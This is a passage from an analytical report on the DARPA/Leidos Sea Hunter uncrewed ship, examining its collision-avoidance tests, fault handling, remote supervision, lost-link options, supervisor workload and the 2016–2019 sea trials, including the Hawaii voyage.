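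Pathfinder completed 101 scenarios at sea over 42 days. Leidos (2014) said that the software changed course and speed to keep the boat outside a 1-kilometer standoff distance. Each scenario, like each simulation completed by then, involved only one other vessel. Leidos left encounters with several vessels, or with an aggressive one, for later tests. COLREGS are hardest to apply in busy water because a ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another.

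Even a perfect record in 101 trials is limited evidence. If the trials had been a random sample of real encounters, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent with zero failures (at 95 percent confidence). Leidos planned the trials, so they were not a random sample.

Leidos also sent Pathfinder on a more realistic trip along the Gulf Intracoastal Waterway, a sheltered but complicated route on the Mississippi coast. Leidos (2015) said the boat covered 35 nautical miles using only a stored chart and commercial radars. It had no preplanned waypoints, and nobody intervened. The software avoided land, shallow water, buoys and other vessels. Accounts of the route differ. Leidos announced that the boat traveled between Gulfport and Pascagoula, while Antanitus wrote that it traveled between Biloxi and Pascagoula. The U.S. Naval Institute added a return trip and mentioned that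 observers were aboard.

The voyage is more convincing than the staged encounters in one respect, because Leidos could not control the other traffic. But it was a single trip, and Leidos did not say how many vessels the boat met or how close they came.

### The argument from simulation to the sea

Antanitus set out four assertions to justify relying on simulation:

1. If simulated results correlate closely with results on the water, further simulations are likely to predict what the ship will do at sea.
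2. If the scores correlate closely with experts' judgment of safe navigation, they can be used to evaluate the path planner.
3. If the scenarios cover situations on the water well, good performance in them will correlate with good performance in any situation.
4. If the simulation, scores and scenarios are all good, and the planner does well, the planner really can navigate safely.

The reasoning is sensible, but Leidos had to make the first three assertions true, and Antanitus gives no correlation figures to show that it did. Leidos had a reasonable procedure for checking the first. *SEA HUNTER and Maritime Autonomous Behaviors* (Barton and Brintzinghoffer, 2018) describes a cycle in which engineers simulated a scenario, asked experts to evaluate the result and verified the simulation with field tests. But those tests used Pathfinder, a boat of about 40 feet, and a simulator that predicts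 its turns accurately may still be wrong about a 132-foot trimaran.

The second assertion depends on experts agreeing about vague rules. Leidos built the Real-time Autonomy COLREGS Evaluator to do the scoring. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which gave technical support on Sea Hunter's autonomy and collision rules, was still working on the measurement problem in 2023, when it described its task as quantifying "a vague set of rules that is open to interpretation". In *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, Heistand and Payne (2025) proposed a way to tell whether a new version of the software performed better than the last. If that remained an open question in 2025, Leidos's scores in 2014 deserve some caution.

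Scenario coverage is the weakest point. A list of 750 situations cannot support a conclusion about "any on-water situation", especially when each situation includes only one other vessel. A small example came later, in May 2017, when Leidos used Pathfinder for seabed surveys. Donaldson and Bernier found that the planner would not start a mission if a waypoint lay inside a keep-out area, such as the space around a stationary vessel. The boat had not hit anything, but the fault would have been a nuisance on a ship with nobody aboard to move the waypoint. Leidos corrected the fault by projecting a moving waypoint ahead of the boat.

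In August 2017 Pathfinder carried out another survey off Panama City, Florida, in an area full of sport fishing boats. Donaldson and Bernier count 22 COLREGS maneuvers during the survey, while Barton and Brintzinghoffer count 25, including nine against simulated vessels. Giving way to the boats was the right response, but it kept the software from returning to its survey line so often that Leidos moved part of the work elsewhere.

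Nearly all of these results come from Leidos. Antanitus published his account in a Navy magazine, but he was a senior capture manager at Leidos, so his job was to win contracts. He called the inshore voyage flawless. In its press release, the company said more modestly that the system had "functioned as designed". None of the public accounts includes the run-by-run data an outsider would need to check either description.

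### Watching the machinery

ACTUV's software had to do what an engineer does on a crewed ship, such as noticing that a pump is running hot and starting another one. JPL's *ACTUV Phase II* describes the laboratory as responsible for health management during a 75-day mission, in addition to its work on planning.

The Leidos patent names two diagnostic programs. Beacon-based Exception Analysis (BEAM) looks for readings that depart from the normal pattern, and the Spacecraft Health Inference Engine (SHINE) applies rules to interpret them. A separate package, the High Level Mission Planner, could change the ship's configuration, including "all the on/off switches".

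Suppose the port engine begins to overheat. BEAM would flag a temperature that does not fit the engine's load, and SHINE would help distinguish a failing cooling pump from a faulty sensor. The mission planner could then shut the engine down. Sea Hunter has two completely separate sets of engine, gears and shaft, so it could continue on the other. The path planner would have to allow for a slower ship, and the mission might have to change as well. CARACaS's planning software was suited to this because it repaired an existing plan one conflict at a time instead of starting again. Meanwhile, the software would send the supervisor an alarm.

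The High Level Mission Planner also received the supervisor's instructions. According to the patent, these could include operating constraints and "conditional behavior logic", which defines how the ship responds to a particular error. This logic could include a rule to turn for home when fuel runs low, but Leidos did not publish the actual rules. On Pathfinder, engineers limited the speed to 8 knots for the May 2017 survey.

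To guard against computer failures, Leidos followed an industry standard for high-availability systems, which keep running when one component fails. Antanitus expected "near-continuous uptime" from the finished system.

There is much less evidence on how well the software handled faults than on how well it avoided collisions. Antanitus's four assertions concern only navigation, and the test figures Leidos published before the launch do not cover how often the software caught a fault or chose the right response. Pathfinder could not have shown this anyway, because its machinery was different and its inshore voyage was far too short to reveal faults that develop over weeks.

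## How a problem at sea reached a human

In an escalation, the ship's software passes a matter, such as an alarm about an overheating engine, to a person for decision. DARPA and Leidos described the equipment for this, but the only kind of escalation they explained in any detail was a radio call from another vessel.

### From the ship to the supervisor

Suppose the engine overheats a thousand miles from land. The software shuts it down and prepares a message, which should at least give the ship's position, the fault and what the software has done about it. The message goes by satellite to a ground station, which forwards it to the supervisor's console. The supervisor reads it, checks the rest of the ship's state, decides what to do and sends an order back the same way. The High Level Mission Planner receives the order, and the path planner works out a new route if the ship needs one.

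If the link is down, the message has to wait on board. According to Antanitus, the main parts of the system exchanged messages in a standard format for uncrewed vehicles, sent over another standard, the Data Distribution Service. Engineers can configure that service to keep a message and deliver it once the receiver reconnects. This would suit an intermittent link, but Antanitus does not say whether Leidos configured it this way.

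The ship also has to select what to send. Besides radar, cameras and machinery readings, Sea Hunter had satellite and inertial navigation and a weather station, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Robot Ship Moves Through System Tests*. Littlefield did not give the capacity of the satellite link. If it carried 100 kilobits per second, a 1,000-byte status report would take less than a tenth of a second to send, so a supervisor could learn about a fault almost at once. A one-megabyte photograph would take 80 seconds.

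The human end of the link was the Remote Supervisory Control Station (RSCS). When Leidos (2016) announced that the station had passed its test, it said a person could use the station to supervise the ship from a distance and give it new missions. The station could be ashore or afloat. On DARPA's press call, Littlefield called ACTUV a "standalone system with its own control station". He considered this temporary, because the crew of a warship that controls several kinds of uncrewed craft does not want a separate console for each.

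Leidos published more about a station of the same name that it used on another vessel. For the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, it automated an LCM-8, an old type of landing craft, to carry supplies ashore. In the slides by Barton and Brintzinghoffer, a satellite network relays commands and data between the craft and its RSCS, where a single operator on shore monitors it under "sparse supervisory control". A second, handheld station lets someone steer the craft directly by line-of-sight radio between the shore and a loiter point. Sea Hunter's arrangement was probably similar, since Leidos built both. But a supply run lasts hours and Sea Hunter was meant to stay out for 70 days, so it may have needed more than one operator.

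### What the supervisor could do

If one engine fails, the supervisor might let the ship continue at a lower speed. If the ship can no longer keep up with a submarine, the supervisor can give it a new task, such as going to a loiter point. The supervisor could also change the software's operating constraints, for example by lowering the maximum speed to spare the remaining engine.

A reporter asked what would stop an enemy from stealing the ACTUV ship and whether it could send a distress signal. Littlefield mentioned crewed vessels and aircraft that might be nearby, but did not answer the question about a distress signal.

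Remote piloting was the fallback if the software could not handle a situation. DARPA never explained publicly which link it would use in mid-ocean. On the landing craft, Leidos confined direct steering to line-of-sight radio, which was sensible because a ship at 15 knots travels about 77 meters in ten seconds. If the operator's picture freezes for that long, it hardly matters in open ocean, but the ship could run aground in a channel.

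A remote pilot needs a working link to the ship and also depends on the ship's own sensors. If a radar has failed or fog obscures the cameras' view, the pilot has the same poor information as the software. Remote piloting is therefore most useful when the sensors work but the software has misinterpreted their data, for instance by classifying an anchored fishing boat as under way.

During the first tests, an operator aboard could respond more quickly, using a removable cockpit to take manual control if the software did something unexpected. Littlefield said that a fully operational ship would have no controls for a human to use. He meant this to protect the ship from thieves, but it would also prevent a friendly boarding party from steering the ship home unless they brought a cockpit.

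### The radio call

Ships often radio each other to agree on how they will pass. Littlefield told reporters that DARPA chose to relay such calls by satellite to a person instead of building "some kind of a Siri-like artificial voice capability". He added that the calls were customary but not strictly part of COLREGS. Breaking Defense and *DARPA Christens New Sea Robot Vessel Sea Hunter*, from the military communications association AFCEA, reported the same arrangement, but both relied on the press call.

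Suppose the officer on a freighter sees an odd-looking trimaran ahead and radios it to propose passing port to port. Sea Hunter's radio picks up the call, and the satellite link carries it to the supervisor on another continent. The supervisor answers, and Sea Hunter's transmitter broadcasts the reply, so the officer may not realize that the speaker isn't aboard.

The signal delay is small, only about a quarter of a second in each direction for speech even through a geostationary satellite some 36,000 kilometers up. The supervisor's unfamiliarity with the scene is a bigger problem. If the two ships are approaching head-on at 15 knots each and the supervisor needs five minutes to find the radar picture and work out who is calling, the ships will be 2.5 nautical miles closer.

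The supervisor must also be able to keep any promise made over the radio. If the supervisor agrees to something different from the path planner's plan, that plan has to be changed in time. DARPA did not explain whether or how the supervisor could enter an agreed passing arrangement into the software. Agreeing to a maneuver that the software is not going to make would be more dangerous than not answering, because the freighter's officer can still follow COLREGS without a radio agreement.

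It is also unclear what would start the relay. If the radio channel were always open to the supervisor, the software would not have to detect calls to ACTUV, but the link would have to stay up and the supervisor would hear every conversation in range. If the relay opened only when someone called ACTUV, the software would have to recognize such calls, which would not be easy because mariners often address an unknown ship by its position or appearance.

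When a reporter asked whether the ship could perceive distress signals, Littlefield's answer covered only bells, whistles and gongs. A radio mayday could presumably reach a person through the relay. Under Littlefield's rule, that person would then have to order the ship to help, because a rescue is a change of mission.

### Triggers and lost links

Software needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, so Leidos must have written such rules. Littlefield's press call, the article by Antanitus, and what Donaldson and Bernier and Barton and Brintzinghoffer published give no alarm rules or thresholds for Sea Hunter, no check-in interval, and no description of what the ship did when it lost its link. Casola (2017), in *System Architecture and Operational Analysis of Medium Displacement Unmanned Surface Vehicle*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis on arming ships of this type with missiles, lists among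 their basic needs that they "reliably receive commands and input from the human supervisors", but he gives no figure for "reliably" in that requirement.

The best-documented alarm comes from Pathfinder, the surrogate vessel. For the August 2017 survey, Leidos added a program that monitored the survey equipment and warned staff ashore when readings went outside preset limits. Donaldson and Bernier also describe a logging program that recorded events such as straying from the survey line or exceeding the maximum speed. People in Panama City, Florida, and Newport, Rhode Island, could watch live displays and two camera feeds. They could also operate the survey equipment remotely, but did so only to show that it was possible.

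This is good evidence that Leidos could build a basic mechanism that checks a reading against a limit and issues a warning. It reveals little about Sea Hunter's alarms because the software monitored sonar and other survey instruments on a crewed boat only a few kilometers offshore. Two radio systems and the cellular network carried the data, so nobody had to wait for a satellite.

Littlefield's example of the loiter point, where the ship waits for further instructions, is the closest thing to a published lost-link rule. If the link is down when the ship arrives, it presumably keeps waiting. But he was describing a normal mission, and the example does not cover a link that fails during a transit or a trail.

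Designers of uncrewed craft usually choose among a few responses to a lost link. The craft can continue its mission, hold its position, or go somewhere it is likely to regain contact, which may mean going home. For ACTUV, each choice has a serious drawback:

- **Continuing the mission** keeps the submarine in contact, but nobody can call the ship off.
- **Holding position** is simple and predictable, but any submarine being trailed escapes.
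- **Returning toward a rendezvous or home** makes the ship easier to recover, but it also abandons the trail and may waste weeks of endurance because of a faulty antenna.

If ACTUV broke off whenever it lost contact with its operators, an enemy who knew this could easily free a submarine by jamming the satellite link. DARPA therefore had a strong reason to let the ship continue, at least for a while. A reasonable compromise would be for the ship to continue for, say, 12 hours and then break off.

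The return path needs protection too, since anyone who could send false orders could take the ship off its mission without jamming anything. Littlefield said the program was using generally understood measures to prevent intrusions, but he did not know whether it was doing more than the rest of the Department of Defense.

The department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons did cover lost links. Under it, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses communications may not select and attack new targets by itself. The directive, which Andrews (2018) highlights in *Concept of Operations for the Tactical use of Autonomous Unmanned Surface Systems*, also called for guidance on how people activate and deactivate such systems. Sea Hunter was unarmed, so the directive did not settle whether it could keep following a submarine without a link.

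### Which problems can wait?

An escalation is useful only if the person's decision gets back to the ship in time:

**time available > link delay + orientation time + command time**

Link delay is the wait for a connection plus the signal's travel time in both directions. Orientation time is how long the supervisor takes to work out what is happening. Command time is how long it takes to choose an order, enter it and have the ship accept it. The figures below are illustrative, because DARPA published none.

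Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each have a closing speed of 30 knots. If they first detect each other 12 nautical miles apart, they would meet in 24 minutes. The supervisor has less time than that because the ship has to turn before they meet. If it should start turning at three nautical miles, six minutes before the meeting, 18 minutes remain for the escalation.

If the supervisor hears from the ship only at a check-in every six hours, a problem that arises at a random moment will wait three hours on average, by which time the encounter is long over. The chance that a check-in falls within the 24 minutes is one in 15, and even then it may come too late. If the link takes one minute, orientation ten and the command two, the supervisor needs 13 minutes, so the check-in has to fall within the first five minutes after detection, which has a one in 72 chance of happening.

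With sparse check-ins, the ship therefore has to avoid collisions on its own. A supervisor who checked in every ten minutes could still miss some encounters, and supervision that frequent would hardly be sparse.

Letting the ship raise an alarm at any time removes the three-hour wait. In the head-on case, the supervisor's decision would now reach the ship after 13 minutes, with five to spare. But this assumes that the ship calls as soon as it detects the other vessel. Software that first tries to resolve the encounter may not call for help until the range is six nautical miles. That leaves 12 minutes before the meeting and only six before the turn, so the decision would arrive too late.

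Slower problems benefit much more from alarms:

| Problem | Time available | Check-in every six hours | Alarm at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on vessel, help requested at 12 nautical miles | 18 minutes | Almost always too late | In time |
| Same vessel, help requested at 6 nautical miles | 6 minutes | Almost always too late | Too late |
| Radio call from another ship | About a minute | Almost always too late | Only if someone can answer immediately |
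| One engine lost, the other working | A day or more | In time | In time |
| Both engines lost, drifting at 1 knot toward a reef 10 nautical miles away | 10 hours | In time only if help is close | In time for help from farther away |

In the last case, a delay can matter even though the deadline is hours away. Suppose a tug can make 12 knots. If it leaves 13 minutes after an alarm, it can start from about 117 nautical miles away and still reach the ship before the ship hits the reef. If the supervisor learns of the failure only at a check-in six hours later, the tug has to be within about 45 nautical miles.

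A ship that has lost all power cannot send an alarm, so the supervisor also needs regular check-ins to know that it is still working. The interval between check-ins determines how far the ship may have gone before anyone notices a problem. After six hours at 15 knots, it could be anywhere within 90 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 25,000 square nautical miles.

The designers could make the ship call its supervisor earlier in fast encounters, but it would then call about many vessels it could have avoided unaided. Each of those calls takes up the supervisor's time, which matters more as one person supervises more ships.

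### How many ships could one person watch?

Researchers who study human-robot teams use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can look after:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person spends on it before it can work alone again. If a ship can run for four hours between check-ins and each check-in takes ten minutes, the fan-out is 240 ÷ 10 + 1, or 25 ships. While one ship runs alone for four hours, the supervisor has time to check the other 24.

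This is an upper limit for a fleet in which nothing goes wrong. In 24 hours, each ship needs a little under six check-ins, or about 58 minutes of attention. If each ship also has one fault a day that takes two hours to deal with, it needs about 178 minutes of attention, and one person can supervise about eight ships (1,440 minutes divided by 178). The "one person" is a single post that several people would have to fill in shifts around the clock.

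Eight ships are still too many for one supervisor if the faults need prompt attention. The supervisor would be busy almost 99 percent of the time, and faults can overlap. If each ship has a fault in progress for two hours out of every 24, and the faults are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of the other seven ships already has a fault when a new one begins. With three ships, the chance falls to 16 percent. A navy that wanted an immediate response would therefore have to assign each supervisor only a few ships or have a second person available.

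Overly sensitive alarms have a similar effect. If each ship alerted the supervisor to about 20 passing vessels a day, and each alert took 12 minutes to handle, the alerts would take four hours a day per ship. One post could then handle fewer than five ships, even with no machinery faults. This is another reason to keep routine collision avoidance on board, besides the short time available in each encounter.

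DARPA did not publish a target for the number of ships per supervisor. On the press call, Littlefield described using ACTUV with other uncrewed vessels as something to explore with the Navy. The calculation shows why the idea was attractive, but its result depends heavily on fault rates, which nobody knew in 2016.

### Losing track of what the ship is doing

The ten minutes the examples allow for orientation may be too short, because a supervisor who has not dealt with a ship for hours has to relearn where it is, what its goal is and which instructions it is following. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness.

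In a 1995 study, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had shared in the decisions kept more of their awareness than those who had left everything to the system. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching the system's solution.

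ACTUV's supervisor was likewise meant to give occasional orders and leave the steering to the software. The experiment used short laboratory tasks, so it cannot show how many minutes a naval supervisor would lose. But if orientation took 20 minutes instead of ten, the supervisor in the head-on example would need 23 minutes in all and would miss the 18-minute deadline even with an immediate alarm.

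Watching the ship more closely has its own problem, because people tend to become less attentive during long watches. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Constantly monitoring a ship that nearly always behaves correctly is a similar task. Short check-ins avoid that kind of fatigue, but the supervisor starts each one with outdated information about the ship's situation.

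A good console could make up some of the difference by showing what has changed since the last check-in, why the ship has called and how long it can wait. For *Human-centered command and control*, Cook and Smallman interviewed specialists about the tasks of supervising autonomous systems. They found that existing displays and tools did not meet even the needs of the time and were unlikely to support the subtler decisions expected of future supervisors. Their work covered military autonomous systems in general, and the RSCS may have been better than most. Leidos has not published a study of how supervisors performed with it.

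Trust also affects the workload. Barton and Brintzinghoffer noted in 2018 that one goal of the Office of Naval Research's follow-on program was to "establish operator trust in safe, reliable operation". Andrews called trust the most controversial topic among Navy leaders. Supervisors who do not trust the ship will check it more often and question its decisions, which increases interaction time and reduces the number of ships they can handle. If they trust it too much, they may accept a wrong classification because so many earlier ones were right.

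On a long mission, the person who answers an alarm will usually not be the one who gave the last order. With eight-hour watches, a single post has 210 watches over a 70-day mission. Each new supervisor needs to know which limits earlier ones changed and why, especially if the person who set a temporary speed limit three weeks ago is now on leave.

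## What the sea trials of 2016 to 2019 showed

Sea Hunter's trials put much less strain on the supervisor than a 70-day mission would. The longest passage with a published duration took ten days, and in the early trials a person aboard could take the helm at any time. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research had agreed on two years of joint tests off San Diego.

### The safety rider

Littlefield had promised an operator for the near-term tests who would keep a lookout and could take the helm. Fortune reported that people would stay on the ship as a backup until the system had proved reliable. Presumably the operator could also go below to check a pump.

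A run with a rider aboard is good evidence that the software can steer if the rider leaves the controls alone. The most useful figure would therefore be how often the rider took over, but the announcements about Sea Hunter do not include it. California requires a similar count from companies that test driverless cars on its roads.

A run with a rider aboard shows much less about remote supervision. The rider is still there if the satellite link fails, and can answer if a freighter calls on the radio. If a supervisor ashore takes 20 minutes to understand an alarm, the delay does no harm and may not show up in the results.

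Leidos had to alter the ship to carry people safely. According to *'A.I., Captain'* (Pressman, 2019), the builders had deliberately made it hard to board, with no handrails or non-slip deck. Leidos added both after the first trips on the Columbia River, and the ship also got a small bolted-on pilot's cabin. Rus Cook, the company's senior program manager for Sea Hunter, compared the additions to "a roof rack on a Corvette". The ship still had a cockpit when Pressman wrote in May 2019, so Littlefield's operational version, with no controls for a human to use, had probably not yet sailed.

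### Summer 2016: testing the ship itself

Leidos finished the performance trials off San Diego on 22 June 2016, with a pilot aboard. Littlefield dated the start of at-sea testing to June in DARPA (2016), so the trials lasted about three weeks at most. They covered speed, maneuverability, stability, behavior in waves, acceleration and fuel consumption. Leidos reported that the ship met or exceeded every objective, according to Warship Technology's *Leidos completes initial testing of ACTUV* (2016).

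These trials, which did not test supervision, were the first chance to measure in open water how fast the real ship could turn and stop. The path planner depended on those figures.

In September Sea Hunter towed a DARPA parafoil called TALONS (Towed Airborne Lift of Naval Systems), which can lift 150 pounds of equipment to between 500 and 1,500 feet. According to DARPA, a handheld radio on the parafoil had more than three times its range at sea level. Littlefield told C4ISRNET that such a relay could give widely separated ships a direct, high-capacity link over the horizon. The radio horizon is about 48 nautical miles away from 1,500 feet, compared with about nine from a 50-foot mast. A supervisor on a crewed ship could therefore be well out of sight of Sea Hunter and not need a satellite link. But DARPA and the Office of Naval Research did not start testing the autonomy software at sea until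 October, so a person was presumably steering during the tow.

### Autumn 2016: the first autonomous mission

On 29 November 2016 Leidos announced that Sea Hunter had completed a mission with several waypoints and "no person directing course or speed changes". A rider probably sat at the controls without touching them, which would be consistent with that wording. Leidos did not give the distance, duration or amount of traffic.

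This result was more modest than it sounds, because an ordinary yacht autopilot can follow a list of waypoints, whereas ACTUV was meant to plan its own. Leidos did not say who chose the waypoints on this mission or whether the ship had to avoid anything.

Leidos also completed a test of the Remote Supervisory Control Station, the last step before longer autonomous operations. It is the only published test from these years specifically about the supervisor's equipment. Leidos did not say where the station was, who operated it or whether the orders went by satellite. If the test used line-of-sight radio in San Diego Bay, it would show that the console worked but not whether a supervisor could manage with an intermittent link.

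### The collision trials of 2017

Littlefield expected tests of collision avoidance to take up most of 2017. He told C4ISRNET that the software continuously calculated the closest point of approach, meaning how near Sea Hunter and another vessel would come if neither changed course or speed. If the other vessel did not give way as expected, Sea Hunter would eventually maneuver by itself.

Suppose a freighter approaches from Sea Hunter's port side and should give way. At four nautical miles, the predicted closest approach is zero. If the freighter turns, the prediction rises to perhaps half a mile, and Sea Hunter can hold its course. If the prediction is still close to zero at two miles, the freighter's crew has probably not noticed. This is a sensible way to program the stand-on duty, but whether it works depends on how long "eventually" is, and Littlefield gave no threshold.

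Between February and September the ship passed three increasingly difficult tests of its sensors and autonomy software. DARPA described the scenarios as "operationally realistic" but did not say how many vessels took part, how close they came or whether anyone aboard intervened. It published no further details before giving up the ship, and so disclosed less than Leidos had about its workboat. It is therefore unclear whether Sea Hunter ever had to deal with several vessels at once, the case that Leidos had left out of its early trials. DARPA also did not say who was aboard, though the 2016 plan called for a rider.

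Sea Hunter also interacted with aircraft carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines during the Trident Warrior exercises in 2017 and 2018, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. This shows that the Navy was willing to let the ship operate near its most valuable vessels. The newspaper did not describe the encounters, so its report cannot be used to judge how well the software performed.

### The transfer to the Office of Naval Research

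The U.S. Naval Institute reported that, under the September 2014 agreement, DARPA would hand over management of the program in January 2017 and the Office of Naval Research would then pay for two more years of tests. The handover was still in progress in April 2017, when Littlefield told Defense News that the Navy's researchers would continue testing for another year and a half. DARPA announced the formal transfer on 30 January 2018.

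The Office of Naval Research planned to automate the processing of sensor data, develop new behaviors for particular missions, and make several uncrewed ships coordinate. Automated processing would help a supervisor directly, because a ship that can process its own sonar and camera data has less to send over the satellite link. DARPA suggested that Sea Hunter could move into Navy operations that year if the tests went well.

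Public information soon became scarcer. In April 2018, CNBC's *The first drone warship just joined the Navy* reported that nearly every element of Sea Hunter was now classified. Its source was Nevin Carr, a Leidos vice president and retired admiral who had once led the Office of Naval Research. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Marks Status of First Unmanned Warship as ‘Classified’* puts the change later, after tests off Hawaii that November. The Navy may have classified the program in stages. Outsiders know only what the Navy allowed people to tell them about the later trials, and it had little reason to publicize failures.

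### San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back

According to Pressman, the Navy wanted an ocean crossing with "no human hands on". Sea Hunter attempted this in October 2018 with nobody aboard, followed by an escort ship carrying 14 support staff. The departure date is not public. At Sea Hunter's cruising speed of 10 knots, the outward passage takes nine or ten days, so it probably left San Diego around 21 October.

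One of Sea Hunter's two engines shut down about 1,500 nautical miles out, in nine-foot swells. Keith Crabtree, a systems engineer at Leidos, crossed to the ship with several others in an inflatable boat. They traced the fault to a software setting, corrected it and had the ship running properly again in under an hour. Pressman believed the handrails that Cook disliked made this possible.

Sea Hunter reached Pearl Harbor on 31 October. The Office of Naval Research ran further tests from there in November. Tim Gorman, a Pacific Fleet spokesman, told Olson (2018) that these were meant to demonstrate endurance and range and to build operators' trust in the ship. The return voyage took ten days, and Pressman reports no incidents.

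Public accounts give different distances for the round trip to Hawaii. The Diplomat (2019) put it at more than 8,300 kilometers, and The War Zone's *Navy’s Sea Hunter Drone Ship Has Sailed Autonomously To Hawaii And Back* gave more than 5,200 miles. Both come to about 4,500 nautical miles, roughly the direct round-trip distance. Leidos (2019) later claimed about 5,000 nautical miles, which may be a rounded figure or may include detours.

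#### The boardings

Leidos first announced the voyage on 31 January 2019. Its *Sea Hunter Reaches New Milestone for Autonomy* (2019) says that nobody was aboard except during "very short duration boardings" from the escort to check the electrical and propulsion systems. The War Zone and The Diplomat both noted that this left open whether the ship had needed repairs. Four months later, Pressman's article reported that an engine had been restarted in mid-ocean during a boarding, which was more than a check.

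Leidos mentioned more than one boarding, while Pressman describes only one, so the total is unknown. Pressman concluded that the ship had passed "with flying colors". The outward leg did not meet the Navy's standard of no human hands, though the return leg may have.

The shutdown is the only fault in these trials with a detailed public account. It would have been a good test of escalation, but nobody has explained how people learned of it. The software may have sent an alarm, or the staff on the escort may have seen the ship slow down. In principle, a supervisor can correct a software setting over a radio link. Engineers instead went aboard, which suggests that the control station could not reach the setting or that nobody could diagnose the fault remotely. Boarding may also have simply been the quickest option with an escort close by.

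Without the escort, a rescue ship making 20 knots from Pearl Harbor, about 750 nautical miles away, would have needed a day and a half to reach Sea Hunter. With its second engine still working, Sea Hunter could perhaps have returned slowly to port by itself. That would have demonstrated the concept more convincingly than a quick repair, but it would have been riskier with the Navy's only ship of this type.

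The software was meant to steer the ship away from anyone who came too close, so either Sea Hunter had stopped or someone had switched this behavior off before the inflatable came alongside for boarding. The supervisor may have been able to switch it off remotely, which would be a useful capability that DARPA had not mentioned.

#### Who was supervising?

Gorman told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that the voyage had demonstrated long-range endurance "under remote human supervisory control". The published accounts do not identify the supervisor, the control station or the link. The supervisor may have been in San Diego or on the escort, and either location would fit DARPA's definition.

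The supervisor's location makes a large difference to judging the result. A supervisor in San Diego would have depended on a satellite for nearly the whole voyage, while one on the escort could have used line-of-sight radio and looked out of the window. Even with the supervisor ashore, 14 people nearby could have warned of trouble, so the voyage cannot show that a distant person would have noticed a problem in time. There is also no published count of the supervisor's orders, which would be the simplest measure of how sparse the supervision was.

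The evidence for autonomous steering is better. Pressman wrote that the navigation and collision-avoidance systems worked "exactly as advertised", and the Navy described the ship as the first to make this round trip autonomously, in a photo caption posted in *Sea Hunter* (Johnston, 2019). But collisions are easy to avoid in the middle of the Pacific, and nobody published how many vessels Sea Hunter met. The hardest traffic would have been near the two harbors, where a person may have been steering remotely.

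The voyage was a short test of endurance. As far as is publicly known, the ship needed hands-on help once in roughly 20 days of sailing. At that rate, it would need help three or four times in a 70-day mission. One failure is far too few to establish a rate, but it does not support the idea that the ship was ready to spend months alone.

### What became of the submarine trail

No public account shows Sea Hunter trailing a submarine. DARPA delivered the ship with a sonar for that task, but in April 2016 Littlefield was still considering which submarine to use for practice, since the US Navy has no diesel-electric submarines. On DARPA's press call he named two possibilities, a US nuclear submarine with a limit on its speed or a foreign navy's submarine. DARPA's January 2018 summary of the program listed tests of autonomy, collision avoidance, TALONS and a mine countermeasures payload, but no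 test of trailing a submarine.

The Navy may have tried to trail a submarine in secret. One hint is that Leidos announced in September 2019 that Sea Hunter had taken part in a major demonstration of an "advanced sensor", which it did not identify. Seapower listed the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport among the supporters, so the sensor may well have been a sonar. Carr praised the lessons learned from operating with nobody on board. But detecting a submarine with a new sensor would not show that Sea Hunter could follow one that was trying to escape, and Leidos did not claim that the sensor had detected a submarine.

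DARPA and the Office of Naval Research had begun to consider uses other than tracking submarines well before the transfer. Littlefield said in 2016 that discussions with the Navy had persuaded DARPA not to build a "one-trick pony". He wanted a vessel that could carry many kinds of equipment, and Sea Hunter had the space and electrical power to do so. Clearing mines was an obvious use, because the Navy does not want to send crews into a minefield. The two agencies tested a mine countermeasures payload at sea in August 2017.

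There was probably also a commercial reason for this. The Navy had not committed to buying any ships after the prototype, and a vessel with several uses is easier to sell than one built for a single difficult mission. By January 2019 the Navy's main interest had shifted again. In an interview that The War Zone summarized, Rear Admiral John Neagley, who ran the Navy's uncrewed ship programs, described ships of this size mainly as scouts and decoys with electronic warfare equipment. The public record does not suggest that anyone dropped the submarine-trailing mission because it had failed.

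The change made the supervisor's job easier in some respects, because a decoy can hold a planned course and a scout can wait for instructions. The Navy could therefore make good use of Sea Hunter without finding out whether the most demanding part of DARPA's concept worked.

### The evidence for each part of the concept

Pressman's article is the most useful evidence from outside the program, but he relied partly on Leidos staff for his account of events at sea. The Pacific Fleet was independent of Leidos, but not of the Navy's plans for the ship. No outside tester has published a report on any of the trials.

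| Part of the concept | Statements by Leidos, DARPA or the Navy | Outside reporting | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with nobody at the helm | Waypoint mission in 2016; Hawaii voyage in 2018 | Pressman describes the voyage | Shown on an ocean crossing |
| Obeying COLREGS | Three tests passed in 2017 | Pressman reports that the system worked, without figures | Plausible, but impossible to check |
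| Giving new orders from a distance | Control station test in 2016 | None | The equipment worked at least once |
| Supervising over an intermittent satellite link | Hawaii voyage under "remote human supervisory control" | None | Not shown, because an escort was present |
| Dealing with faults unaided | Short boardings to "check" systems | Pressman describes the engine repair | Not shown; people fixed the one fault described |
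| Staying at sea for months | Hawaii voyage cited as proof of endurance | Pressman gives ten days for the return | About ten days |
| Carrying different payloads | TALONS, mine countermeasures and an unnamed sensor | C4ISRNET interviewed Littlefield about TALONS | Shown in individual tests |
| Trailing a submarine | Sonar delivered with the ship | None | Not publicly shown |

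## Who supervised the ships after the 2018 transfer

A science agency managed Sea Hunter during its 2018 voyage to Hawaii, and the builder's engineers repaired an engine that failed on the trip. Over the next few years the Navy handed the work to sailors, first at a squadron in San Diego and then at a specialized unit in Port Hueneme. The Navy has named most of the officers in command but has announced far less about who sat at the console.

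### From researchers to sailors

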